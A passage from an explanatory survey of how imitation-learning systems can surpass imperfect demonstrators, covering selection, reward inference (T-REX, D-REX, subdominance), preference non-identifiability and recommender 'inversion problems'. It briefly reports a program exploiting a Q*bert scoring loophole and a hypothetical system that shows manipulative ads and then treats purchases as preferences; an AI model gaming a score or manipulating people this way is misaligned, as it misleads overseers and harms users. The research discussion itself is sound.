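The proof compares the model with each person. The model differs from A only when it answers as B would, so its lead over A on question *x* is g(b|x)·(r_b(x) − rₐ(x)). Similarly, its lead over B is g(a|x)·(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)). To beat both people, the model needs both leads to be positive on average, so their sum must be positive too. That sum is the expression above.

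For example, a chemist and a historian might take a test split equally between their two subjects, each answering 90% of questions correctly in their own subject and 50% in the other's.

| | Chemistry | History | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Historian | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Model, if both write equally about both subjects | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model, if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject | 82% | 82% | 82% |
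| Model, if each writes 20% of the text on their own subject | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The model in the fourth row beats both people without low-temperature sampling, since it gives each answer exactly as often as the data do.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the chemist also gets 85% of history questions right, the chemist's average rises to 87.5%. With the same 80% shares, the model scores 82% on chemistry and 89% on history, an average of 85.5%. The expression is still positive, at 0.135, but the model does worse than the chemist because it sometimes gives the historian's answers on chemistry.

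### Simulated experts and invented facts

To test the three modes, the researchers took a network of about 54,500 facts based on Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. A typical fact was that the place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss. Simulated experts with partly wrong versions of these facts wrote millions of paragraphs, and a language model then learned from those paragraphs.

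In the denoising experiment, every expert knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen wrong belief about each of the others. A model trained on 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different accuracy on each cluster. Each expert knew only 1% of all the facts in one version and 10% in another. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, controlled how strongly experts favoured clusters they knew well. An expert with accuracy *s* on a cluster wrote down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). The researchers tested values of α from 0.8 to 1. The model's accuracy rose with α and was nearly perfect with enough experts.

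The paper presents selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but this experiment may not test that. As the paper describes it, the simulation corrupted each expert's facts separately, much as in the denoising experiment, so wrong answers could still cancel out. If one expert in 100 knows a cluster perfectly, the other 99 know nothing about it, and α is 0.9, then the knowledgeable expert always writes the fact down and each of the others does so one time in ten. That makes about ten wrong statements for every right one. The right answer is still the most common if the wrong ones all differ, but if they repeat one popular mistake, the model will learn the mistake. To prevent this, α would have to exceed about 0.99, which means the other 99 experts would almost never write about the cluster.

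### Questions no single expert could answer

The generalization experiment used two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. Each simulated expert knew only the facts in a single cluster and made no mistakes. One expert might know who wrote the film, while another knew which award that writer won. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on the experts' paragraphs and up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single expert's knowledge, then tested it on questions that needed facts from two experts.

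The model scored 34% with all 80,000 examples, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common answer of the right type. Its accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, but varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference. The model knew almost all of the single facts, so its errors came mostly from failing to combine them.

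The model did much better, scoring over 60%, when it wrote down the intermediate answer before the final one. Once it has named the screenwriter, it only has to name the screenwriter's award, which one of the experts knew. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* therefore describes this as reducing generalization to selection.

The paper also offers a theory of when a model will learn to combine facts. Memorising *N* two-step facts takes *N* entries in a table, whereas working them out takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed overhead. A learner biased towards simple solutions should therefore switch to working them out once *N* is large enough. But the model got only 34% without writing out the step, even though the 80,000 two-step facts far outnumbered the 54,500 single facts. Either the overhead is large or networks like this one do not reliably find the simplest solution.

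### Text that records more than its authors knew

So far the knowledge has come from the demonstrators, even if no single one had all of it. Text can also record things that its authors did not work out, as Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions did. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, extends this point to language models such as GPT-4. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Its author only had to multiply, but a model given the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists write up results they observed, while a model predicting the results section has to anticipate them. Writers may also spend hours revising a passage that the model must predict one token at a time.

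Yudkowsky also applies the argument to mistakes. Someone who can predict your mistakes and imitate you convincingly need not make as many mistakes as you do. In chess, a model that predicts when beginners will leave their queen open to capture may do so partly by detecting that the queen is in danger.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised two objections. The first was that the post describes the training task, which does not establish what kind of system the training produces. (Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise treats prediction as a description that fits an AI at some levels and not at others.) The second was to Yudkowsky's claim that the task is harder than being a human. Predicting all text perfectly is beyond people, but predicting it moderately well may not be, and any real model falls short of perfect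 prediction. Neither objection refutes the narrower claim that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model has passed human ability, which Yudkowsky confirmed was what he meant. A model may still fail to achieve that improvement, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in the post that GPT will not factor large numbers.

Even a model that has learned more than its demonstrators may not use that knowledge, because it is trained to produce the most likely continuation. If the game so far looks like a beginner's, the most likely next move is a beginner's move. Adam Karvonen studied this in 2024 in a language model trained only to predict the next character in records of chess games. The model had learned to estimate the players' skill because this helped it predict their moves. Karvonen compared the model's internal activity on strong and weak players' games to derive a "skill vector". Adding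 this vector to the model's activity while it played raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. The model had learned to distinguish skill levels without labels, but Karvonen needed the players' ratings to find out which direction corresponded to stronger play.

### Estimating who is good

When no ratings exist, a method has to infer the demonstrators' skill from the demonstrations. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that all the recorded actions come from two policies, a good one and a poor one, and that demonstrators differ only in how often they follow each. A demonstrator's expertise *e* is the share of their recorded actions that come from the good policy. The training data doesn't include these shares or label which actions are good.

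1. It starts with a random guess of each demonstrator's expertise.
2. It trains a network to tell which demonstrator each action came from. Together with the current guesses of expertise, this gives every action a score, the estimated probability that it came from the good policy.
3. It sets each demonstrator's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5, then repeats step 2 with the new values. If everyone's expertise comes out nearly the same, it starts again from new guesses.
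4. An expert checks the labels of five actions. If most are the wrong way round, the system swaps "good" and "poor" throughout.
5. The system practises the task in a simulator, with the score as its reward. As it practises, it retrains the scoring network, treating its own attempts as poor behaviour, and keeps updating its selection of the best demonstrated actions.

Step 2 works because good actions come disproportionately from good demonstrators. With two demonstrators whose expertise is 0.9 and 0.1, and equal amounts of data from each, a good action has a 90% chance of having come from the first. The differences are much smaller when all the demonstrators are poor. The hardest test had six demonstrators, with expertise from 0.05 to 0.15. A good action then had a 25% chance of having come from the most skilled demonstrator and an 8% chance of having come from the least skilled. For poor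 actions, the chances were 16% and 18%.

The demonstrators in this test were programs. Pan and colleagues trained controllers for four simulated bodies, used an early version of each as the poor policy and the final version as the good one, and combined records of their behaviour. The table gives average rewards in the test where all six demonstrators were poor.

| Simulated body | Poor policy | Good policy | Behaviour cloning | Imitation of the good records only | Pan and colleagues' method |
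|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 1,473 | 5,542 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 3,754 | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 28 | 244 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 437 | 3,533 | 2,962 |

Behaviour cloning did about as well as the poor policy. The new method did far better, and on Ant it beat a system that imitated only the truly good records. The new method also seems to have surpassed every demonstrator. If a demonstrator's reward is the average of the two policies' rewards, weighted by expertise, the best demonstrator on Ant would earn about 2,100. But the method never matched the good policy, which had supplied a tenth of the data. It found excellent behaviour hidden in the records, and a group of people who are all poor at a task may not behave excellently even a tenth of the time.

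Besides the five expert checks, of which one was nearly enough, the method also needs a simulator to practise in and someone to choose what fraction of the demonstrations to treat as good in step 5. Pan and colleagues set this to the true fraction, 10%. On Ant, raising it to 15% cut the reward from 5,932 to 3,663, and raising it to 20% cut it to 1,757. Lowering it to 5% did almost no harm. People with real mixed-quality data would not know the true fraction, and the method's own estimates of expertise would have misled them here, because those estimates averaged about 20% on Ant before the practice stage.

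### When two groups act in opposite ways

The expert checks in step 4 are necessary because of a limit that applies to every method. Suppose half of a group of drivers always pass an obstacle on the left and the other half always pass it on the right. Only one side is safe, but the records contain only what the drivers did, so they would be the same whichever side was safe. Any procedure that uses only these records must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. More drivers or a larger network would not help.

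The same symmetry exists in Pan and colleagues' model. A share *e* of a demonstrator's data comes from the good policy and the remaining 1 − *e* from the poor one. If we swap the names of the two policies and replace *e* with 1 − *e*, the mixture stays the same. So the system can sort the actions into two groups, but it cannot determine which group is better.

Many methods deal with this by making an assumption about the demonstrators. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, list three earlier methods that assume most demonstrations are good, which doesn't help when the groups are equally large. ILEED, a 2022 method that Pan and colleagues compare with their own, assumes that poor behaviour is close to random. It therefore treats the more consistent group as the better one. This fails when both groups are equally consistent,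 and it favours the wrong group when the worse demonstrators are more consistent.

Otherwise the missing information has to come from outside the demonstrations, for instance from an expert, a recorded accident or a ranking of whole demonstrations from which the system infers a reward. Pan and colleagues need only one reliable answer because their model divides demonstrators into good and poor in the same way in all situations. If the drivers who pass on the safe side are worse at parking, the system needs a separate answer about parking.

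### Weighting and filtering

The simplest way to use a measure of demonstration quality is to discard the worst demonstrations. Sojib and colleagues rank recordings of robot movements by smoothness, assuming that jerky movement shows a lack of skill. Their measure breaks the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations and adds up their power. They tested it on recordings that already had quality labels from 1 (worse) to 3 (better), with an average of 1.99. After they removed the half that their measure ranked lowest, the average rose to between 2.47 and 2.67 on four sets of recordings. A perfect ranking would have given 2.67.

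This is an impressive result for a method that uses no labels, but the measure may be detecting length rather than smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the power summed over all frequencies is proportional to the sum of the squared positions. The measure, as the paper defines it, therefore grows with the length of the recording, and a slow demonstration scores badly even if it is perfectly smooth. Beginners tend to take longer, so length could be a good guide to skill on these tasks, but it would be misleading on tasks where working slowly gives better results.

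Discarding whole demonstrations also loses the good parts of bad ones. A person who drops a block and picks it up again has shown the robot both a mistake and how to recover from it. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) weight short segments instead. People mark when a demonstrator begins to correct a mistake and whether each attempt succeeded. From 30 of these labelled recordings per task, a network learns to estimate how well the task is going. Its estimates fall before a correction and rise after it. Behaviour cloning then weights each segment according to how much the estimate rises during it. A segment with average progress gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations below average gets a weight of 0.

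On four tasks with a real robot arm, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 41% of trials on average and the weighted version in 80%. On the hardest task, opening a drawer, the success rate rose from 10% to 60%. Each task had only 20 trials, but the difference is too large to be chance. When the weights came from a network trained only on progress and outcomes, without the marked corrections, the success rate was 63%, so the marks contributed a good part of the gain.

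A weight shows how much to trust a segment but not what was wrong with it. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore train policies with short verbal descriptions of how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how to correct it. This extra detail comes from rules the researchers wrote to generate the descriptions, and the method also needs demonstrations already known to be expert.

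### Asking for high quality

A system can also learn from all of the data, bad parts included, if each action carries a label for its quality. After training, its users ask for actions with the "good" label. By Bayes' rule, the system should then choose actions in proportion to

P(action) · P(good | action).

Suppose that in some situation 80% of people take action A, which turns out well 10% of the time, and 20% take action B, which turns out well 90% of the time. Low-temperature sampling would choose A because it is more common. A system trained on actions labelled by whether they turned out well, and then asked for a good action, would choose B with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Because the labels apply to single actions, the system can also combine the best parts of different people's work and so do better than any of them.

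*π*0.6* (2025) describes a robot-control model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained with a method called Recap. Training begins with tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. A separate network learns to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish its task, with a large penalty for failure. An action gets the label "Advantage: positive" if it brings the robot closer to success than the network predicted, by a large enough margin, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The robot then attempts the task while the model is prompted to produce positive actions, and the company retrains the model on the results.

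The outside signals are the time taken and people's judgements of whether each attempt succeeded. For some tasks, human operators also take over when the robot goes wrong, and the system labels all their actions as positive. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) admit in *π*0.6* that this is a simplification, since operators do not always act optimally.

The final model completed more than twice as many espresso drinks and varied laundry items per hour as a version fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, and it failed roughly half as often. In one experiment that Amin and colleagues ran without human corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts increased the number folded per hour by 50%. Two other ways of learning from the same data, one of which mostly ignored the poor actions, did clearly worse.

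Recap goes beyond imitation by having the robot try things out and learn from the outcomes. This can also help with the two-groups problem, since a failed attempt shows which way of acting was worse. The published comparisons are with other versions of the model, so they show that the robot improved on what it had learned by imitation, but not whether it became better than the people who gave the demonstrations. Physical Intelligence mentions superhuman performance only as something such robots might eventually reach.

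Physical Intelligence's next model, which Ai, Amin and colleagues describe in *π0.7* (2026), was trained with more detailed labels. Each recording carries its duration and a quality score from 1 to 5, and human annotators mark the segments that contain mistakes. Without this information, they write, a model trained on such varied data would average different ways of doing a task and do it badly. They report that this single model folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes as well as the separate Recap models for those tasks, and sometimes faster. However, its training data included recordings made while those models were being trained, so some of its demonstrators were robots that had already improved through practice, and the labels helped it distinguish their best attempts.

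## Inferring what people were trying to do

Labels and weights help a system decide which recorded actions to copy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same records to find the reward function that the demonstrators were trying to satisfy. A system that knows the aim can pursue it with quicker reactions or longer planning than the demonstrators had. For example, a program that worked out from beginners' games that the aim of chess is checkmate would have no reason to copy the beginners' mistake of leaving the queen open to capture. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy. Engineers often prefer to learn a reward function when a system has to work in new environments.

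### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Most versions assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as the minutes a drive takes and the number of times the driver brakes hard. The program is given the features but not the weights, which measure how much each feature matters to the demonstrator.

1. The program starts with a guess at the weights.
2. It finds the policy that scores best under those weights, by planning or by practising in a simulator.
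3. It compares this policy's behaviour with the demonstrations and changes the weights so that the demonstrated behaviour scores better relative to the alternatives.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the demonstrations look nearly optimal, then adopts the policy that is best under the final weights.

The stopping point in step 4 keeps the program's behaviour close to the demonstrator's. Suppose a commuter takes a long road by the river every morning because she doesn't know about a shortcut. A reward for river views makes her route look optimal, so the program infers that she likes rivers, and it takes the long road too.

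An early technique called feature matching trains a learner to have the same average total for every feature as the demonstrators. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains that the learner's average cost then equals the demonstrators' whatever the weights are, because the cost is a weighted sum of those totals. If drivers average 30 minutes and four hard brakings, a learner with the same averages does exactly as well as they do, whether passengers care only about time or only about comfort. This guarantee is useful when nobody knows the weights, but it prevents the learner from doing better than the demonstrators as well as from doing worse.

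Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used version from 2008, allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose a course of action with a probability proportional to exp(value). If one of two options is better by 1, such a person picks it 73% of the time. The program works backwards from choices to values. If someone picks option A 80% of the time, it infers that A is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more than the alternative. If A really is better, the program can now choose it every time and outperform the person. But if A is a mistake that the person makes 80% of the time, the program will wrongly infer that A is what the person wants.

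This assumption therefore works much like low-temperature sampling, removing occasional slips but preserving habitual ones. Its one advantage over such sampling is that the same weights apply in every situation, so sensible choices in some situations can outweigh errors in others. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that a program using the learned weights can outdo every demonstration, but warn that a few very bad demonstrations can severely distort the weights.

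### Knowing which features are good

The computer scientists Umar Syed and Robert Schapire found a way past the demonstrator in 2007 by adding one piece of knowledge. Their method assumes that somebody can tell it which features are good and which are bad, though not how much each one matters. If we write every feature as a cost, with weights *w* that are never negative and add up to 1, the method looks for the policy π that achieves

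max over π of min over w of Σₖ wₖ · (fₖ(demonstrators) − fₖ(π)),

where fₖ is the average total of cost *k*. The inner minimum chooses the weights least favourable to the learner. These put everything on the cost where the learner's lead is smallest, so the method in effect maximises its smallest lead.

For example, one driving policy might be five minutes faster than the demonstrators and brake hard one time fewer, for a smallest lead of 1. Another might be 12 minutes faster but brake hard one more time, for a smallest lead of −1. The method selects the first policy, because the second would be worse than the demonstrators' driving for a passenger who cares only about comfort. (In practice, someone has to put minutes and hard brakings on comparable scales.) Matching the demonstrators gives a smallest lead of 0, so the method need never do worse than their average, and it does better whenever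 some policy improves on every measure.

Dawes's experiments with random weights also relied on knowing the sign of each weight, and the signs again accounted for most of the models' success. But the signs come from outside the demonstrations, and they are hard to supply when the input is a screen of pixels, because no single pixel is good or bad.

### Learning from ranked attempts

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which uses a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best instead of the signs. T-REX looks for a reward function that explains the ranking, and none of the demonstrations has to be nearly optimal. If a robot covers 10 metres in the worst demonstration, 20 in the next and 30 in the best, a reward for moving forward explains the order. The same reward function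 gives an even higher score to covering 100 metres, which the robot does not do in any demonstration.

A neural network r̂ assigns a reward to each state *s*, such as a frame of a video game. The training program adjusts it to minimise

L = − Σ log [ exp(Σ r̂(s) over τⱼ) / (exp(Σ r̂(s) over τᵢ) + exp(Σ r̂(s) over τⱼ)) ],

where the outer sum runs over all pairs in which recording τⱼ ranks above recording τᵢ. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct order. If the better recording has a predicted total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the totals are the wrong way round, the pair adds 2.13. A network that gives every state a reward of zero would make any behaviour optimal, but here it adds 0.69 for every pair, so the ranking counts against it. (Developers use a loss of the same form to train reward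 models for language models.) Once the network can predict the ranking, a second program learns by trial and error to earn as much of the predicted reward as it can.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots, which had to move forward as fast as possible, and on eight Atari video games. To produce the demonstrations, they trained a program with the true reward, saved copies at intervals during training, recorded an attempt by each copy and ranked the attempts by their true scores. In a separate test, they used recordings of novice human players, also ranked by true score. The table shows some of the results.

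| Task | Demonstrators | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah robot, worst demonstrations | Partly trained programs | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Hopper robot, worst demonstrations | Partly trained programs | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Ant robot, better demonstrations | Partly trained programs | 54.6 | 7.3 |
| Breakout | Partly trained programs | 32 | 221 |
| Hero | Partly trained programs | 13,235 | 0 |
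| Space Invaders | Novice people | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | Novice people | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | Novice people | 1,360 | 551 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it learned from programs, and in three of five when it learned from people. It failed in games that require navigating a maze while balancing several objectives. The Atari figures come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method typically performs. The demonstrations were also very poor. The best Q*bert demonstration scored 800, while an earlier method had learned from one that scored 99,450.

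The choice of demonstrators probably helped too. Each saved copy of a program in training tends to do the same things a little better than the one before, so extending the trend leads towards the fully trained program. People's mistakes may not form such a trend, so the tests with novices are better evidence. Ranking demonstrations by true score also gives the method information about the reward function it is supposed to infer.

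Brown and colleagues addressed part of this by asking online workers to rank the programs' Atari recordings, taking the majority opinion of six workers on each pair. These opinions agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In the racing game Enduro, where the workers did little better than chance, T-REX learned almost nothing. In another test, on the simulated robots, the researchers assumed that a program's later attempts in training were better than its earlier ones, and got similar results on most tasks without ranking them by score.

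### Making the ranking from noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a follow-up method that doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. D-REX clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then makes the clone choose a set share of its actions at random (2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% in the Atari tests). It assumes that more random actions mean worse behaviour, ranks the clone's attempts accordingly and passes them to T-REX.

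D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again with partly trained programs as demonstrators. On HalfCheetah it scored 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration. Its scores on six Atari games were 39% higher on average, excluding Q*bert, where the program exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

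The paper also proves a sufficient condition for outperforming the demonstrator. Let J* be the expected total reward of the best possible policy and J_D that of the demonstrations, both under the true reward function. The learner is certain to do better than the demonstrations if

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

- γ is the discount factor. A reward *t* steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ).
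- ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error that the learned reward function makes about any state.
- ε_Φ is the feature mismatch, the largest difference between the discounted feature totals of the best policy and those of the learner's policy.

The right-hand side is the most by which the learner can fall short of the optimum. The absolute values of the feature weights add up to at most 1, so failing to reach the best feature totals costs at most ε_Φ. Errors in the reward function add up over time to at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), and this counts twice because the learner may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue its own. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of at most 0.1 and a feature mismatch of 0.5, the threshold is

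0.5 + (2 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5.

The demonstrator must therefore fall short of the optimum by more than 2.5. This is a considerable shortfall, since the largest possible total is 10 if no single reward exceeds 1. The condition helps explain the strong results with very poor demonstrators, who leave the most room for improvement. Engineers cannot use it to predict whether D-REX will work, because computing either error requires the true reward function.

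The assumption about noise also fails for habitual mistakes. If a driver always brakes too late, the clone will too. Random actions disrupt this habit, so late braking is most common in the attempts that D-REX ranks highest, and the learned reward function may reward it as part of the aim. Like the clinicians' models, D-REX can remove what a demonstrator does inconsistently, but it cannot detect an error that the demonstrator always makes.

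### Beating every demonstration on every cost

The methods so far try to recover a reward function. Ziebart and colleagues instead try to beat each demonstration on every measured cost. A learner that is at least as good on all of them is at least as good by any weights, even if every demonstrator weighs the costs differently. This is usually impossible to achieve for all demonstrations at once, so the method minimises a quantity called subdominance, which measures how far the learner is from achieving it. For cost *k*, it is

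max(0, αₖ · (fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration)) + 1).

The method adds up the subdominance over the costs, or takes the largest. The learned number αₖ sets the margin by which the learner has to beat a demonstration. If αₖ is 0.5 and a demonstration has a cost of 10, a learner with a cost of 12 has a subdominance of 2, and one with a cost of 9 still has 0.5. At 8 or below, the subdominance is zero and that demonstration no longer affects training. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat, so they soon stop affecting training, and the good ones end up determining what the system learns without anyone having to identify them.

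In the test, twenty people each moved a computer cursor to a target 300 times. The performance measures were based on the cursor's distance from the target, speed and acceleration. The system beat 78% of the demonstrations held back for testing on every measure, compared with 50% for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the older method's figure to 72% at best. Pointing a cursor is a favourable case, though, because people's failings are mostly imprecise movements and the measures that matter are easy to list.

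*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to neural networks that learn by trial and error. It builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions satisfice, meaning they settle for what is acceptable to them rather than look for the best. The system tries to be acceptable to each demonstrator by beating that person's attempt on all the costs, or by beating the best segments of that attempt. The paper also reports a weakness in T-REX. When T-REX learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, it kept the pole upright but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had, so it did better on one cost by doing worse on another.

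Shah and colleagues also recorded non-experts playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players' held-out attempts averaged 173 points. One version of the new method scored 193, which was above that average but well below the best attempt's score of 303. The method's four other versions scored between −487 and 6. The earlier methods also did badly, with scores from −75 for behaviour cloning down to −569 for T-REX.

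Engineers who use subdominance don't have to model people's mistakes, a task Ziebart and colleagues consider daunting, but someone has to list the quantities the system should minimise. If the list for a household robot includes time and electricity but not noise, the robot can use less of both than people do and still be unbearably noisy to live with.

### One person and a bag of crisps

All these methods add something to the demonstrations: signs, a ranking, an assumption about noise or a list of costs. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why such an addition is necessary. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both *p*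 and *R*.

Suppose Nadia eats crisps every evening and keeps telling her friends that she wishes to stop. At least four explanations fit.

| What Nadia wants | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| To eat fewer crisps | Sensibly, except that she gives in to temptation | Keep crisps out of the house |
| Exactly what she does | Perfectly | Buy crisps |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever she wants | It makes no difference |
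| The opposite of everything she does | As badly as possible | Prevent whatever she would do |

Her words do not establish which explanation is right, because speaking is also behaviour. The explanation that she chooses perfectly uses a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so she earns a point for the crisps and another for complaining about them.

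Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Watching Nadia for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. The previous section's drivers, half of whom pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, presented a similar problem, but between two groups rather than within one person.

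Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not exclude the last three, absurd-looking ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can generate Nadia's policy in one easy step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, which puts them close to the minimum. The sensible explanation also has a counterpart with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever its reward function favours. The counterpart is only two minus signs longer, so we cannot use simplicity to determine even whether Nadia would rather eat fewer crisps or more.

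These parts of the argument hold for any programming language in which such basic operations are short. The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of someone's biases must specify how strong each one is in each situation. For instance, asking people to think of the last digits of their social security number affected what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

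*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that builds on the paper, points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful. The four explanations of Nadia's behaviour also predict what she will do equally well. But a system meant to help her has to act on one of them, and they would lead it to take different actions.

People infer each other's aims all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. The theorem shows only that a system cannot derive them all from behaviour, so it leaves open how well a system could do if it had the right ones.

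### Predicting people and improving on them

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible series of observations. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

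Christiano argues that engineers usually improve AI systems by making them more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person. To do better, a system needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. Greater accuracy doesn't provide this, because it doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad part. Asking what the human brain evolved to achieve doesn't help either, since the answer is probably reproductive success, which is not the goal most people want an assistant to pursue.

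Christiano accepts that inverse reinforcement learning works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. It probably won't be enough for designing a city or running a company. The experiments so far fit this view, since the successes of T-REX, D-REX and subdominance all come from games, simulated robots and cursor movements.

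### The inversion problem in recommendation systems

Many commercial systems learn from people's behaviour without modelling their mistakes. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary smart pantry that is meant to learn its owner's preferences by tracking what the owner eats. The owner cannot resist crisps and has always kept only a few small bags at home. Because the pantry equates what the owner eats with what the owner prefers, it responds to the disappearing crisps by ordering larger bags, then more of them, and the owner eats far more than before.

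Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the system has to work backwards from behaviour to a state of mind that the data don't record. They compare it to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return gives the distance to an object only if one knows the speed of sound in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring a state of mind would similarly require a psychological theory of how it produces behaviour. More data on behaviour would improve the predictions but wouldn't supply that theory. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise argue that algorithms fail to reflect users' preferences when psychological biases affect the behaviour the algorithms learn from.

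A social media feed that ranks posts by how likely a user is to respond to them works much like the pantry. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 2022 audit of Facebook's News Feed, which found that it ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users in the United States, and the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Kleinberg and colleagues connect these findings with psychological research in which people favour their own group more when they act automatically than when they deliberate. The explanation is plausible, but the ranking alone cannot show what users would choose on reflection. Experiments in which people gave up social media and ended up happier are more direct evidence that people's use of a service doesn't always reflect how much it benefits them. But those experiments tested leaving the service altogether, so they don't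 show how it should rank posts.

Such a system also changes the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The pantry's larger bags have the same effect, because every extra bag the owner eats looks like more proof that they love crisps.

Kleinberg and colleagues extend the argument to experts. They argue that a system that predicts radiologists' diagnoses will automate their failings along with their expertise. Studies suggest, for example, that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. The argument is partly too pessimistic about fatigue, because Goldberg's models of clinicians outperformed the clinicians themselves by removing this kind of inconsistency. It applies better to errors that most radiologists share, such as forgetting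 how rare a disease is.

### Adding what behaviour leaves out

One reply is to assume that people make certain typical errors. Tan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts and then plans again. Their system can therefore infer a goal even from a failed attempt. If somebody walks up to a locked door without the key, the natural conclusion is that they want to get through but planned badly.

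Other researchers have inferred people's preferences together with a bias called hyperbolic discounting, in which the present counts for too much. Suppose Nadia gets 4 units of pleasure from eating crisps and suffers 6 units of harm a day later, and she divides the weight of anything *t* days away by 1 + *t*. With the bag in front of her, eating is worth 4/1 − 6/2 = 1, so she eats. On a shopping trip four days earlier, it was worth 4/5 − 6/6 = −0.2, so she would have left the bag on the shelf. Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate would never change their mind in this way. With hyperbolic discounting, avoiding crisps in the shop and eating them at home fit a single set of preferences, in which the harm outweighs the pleasure.

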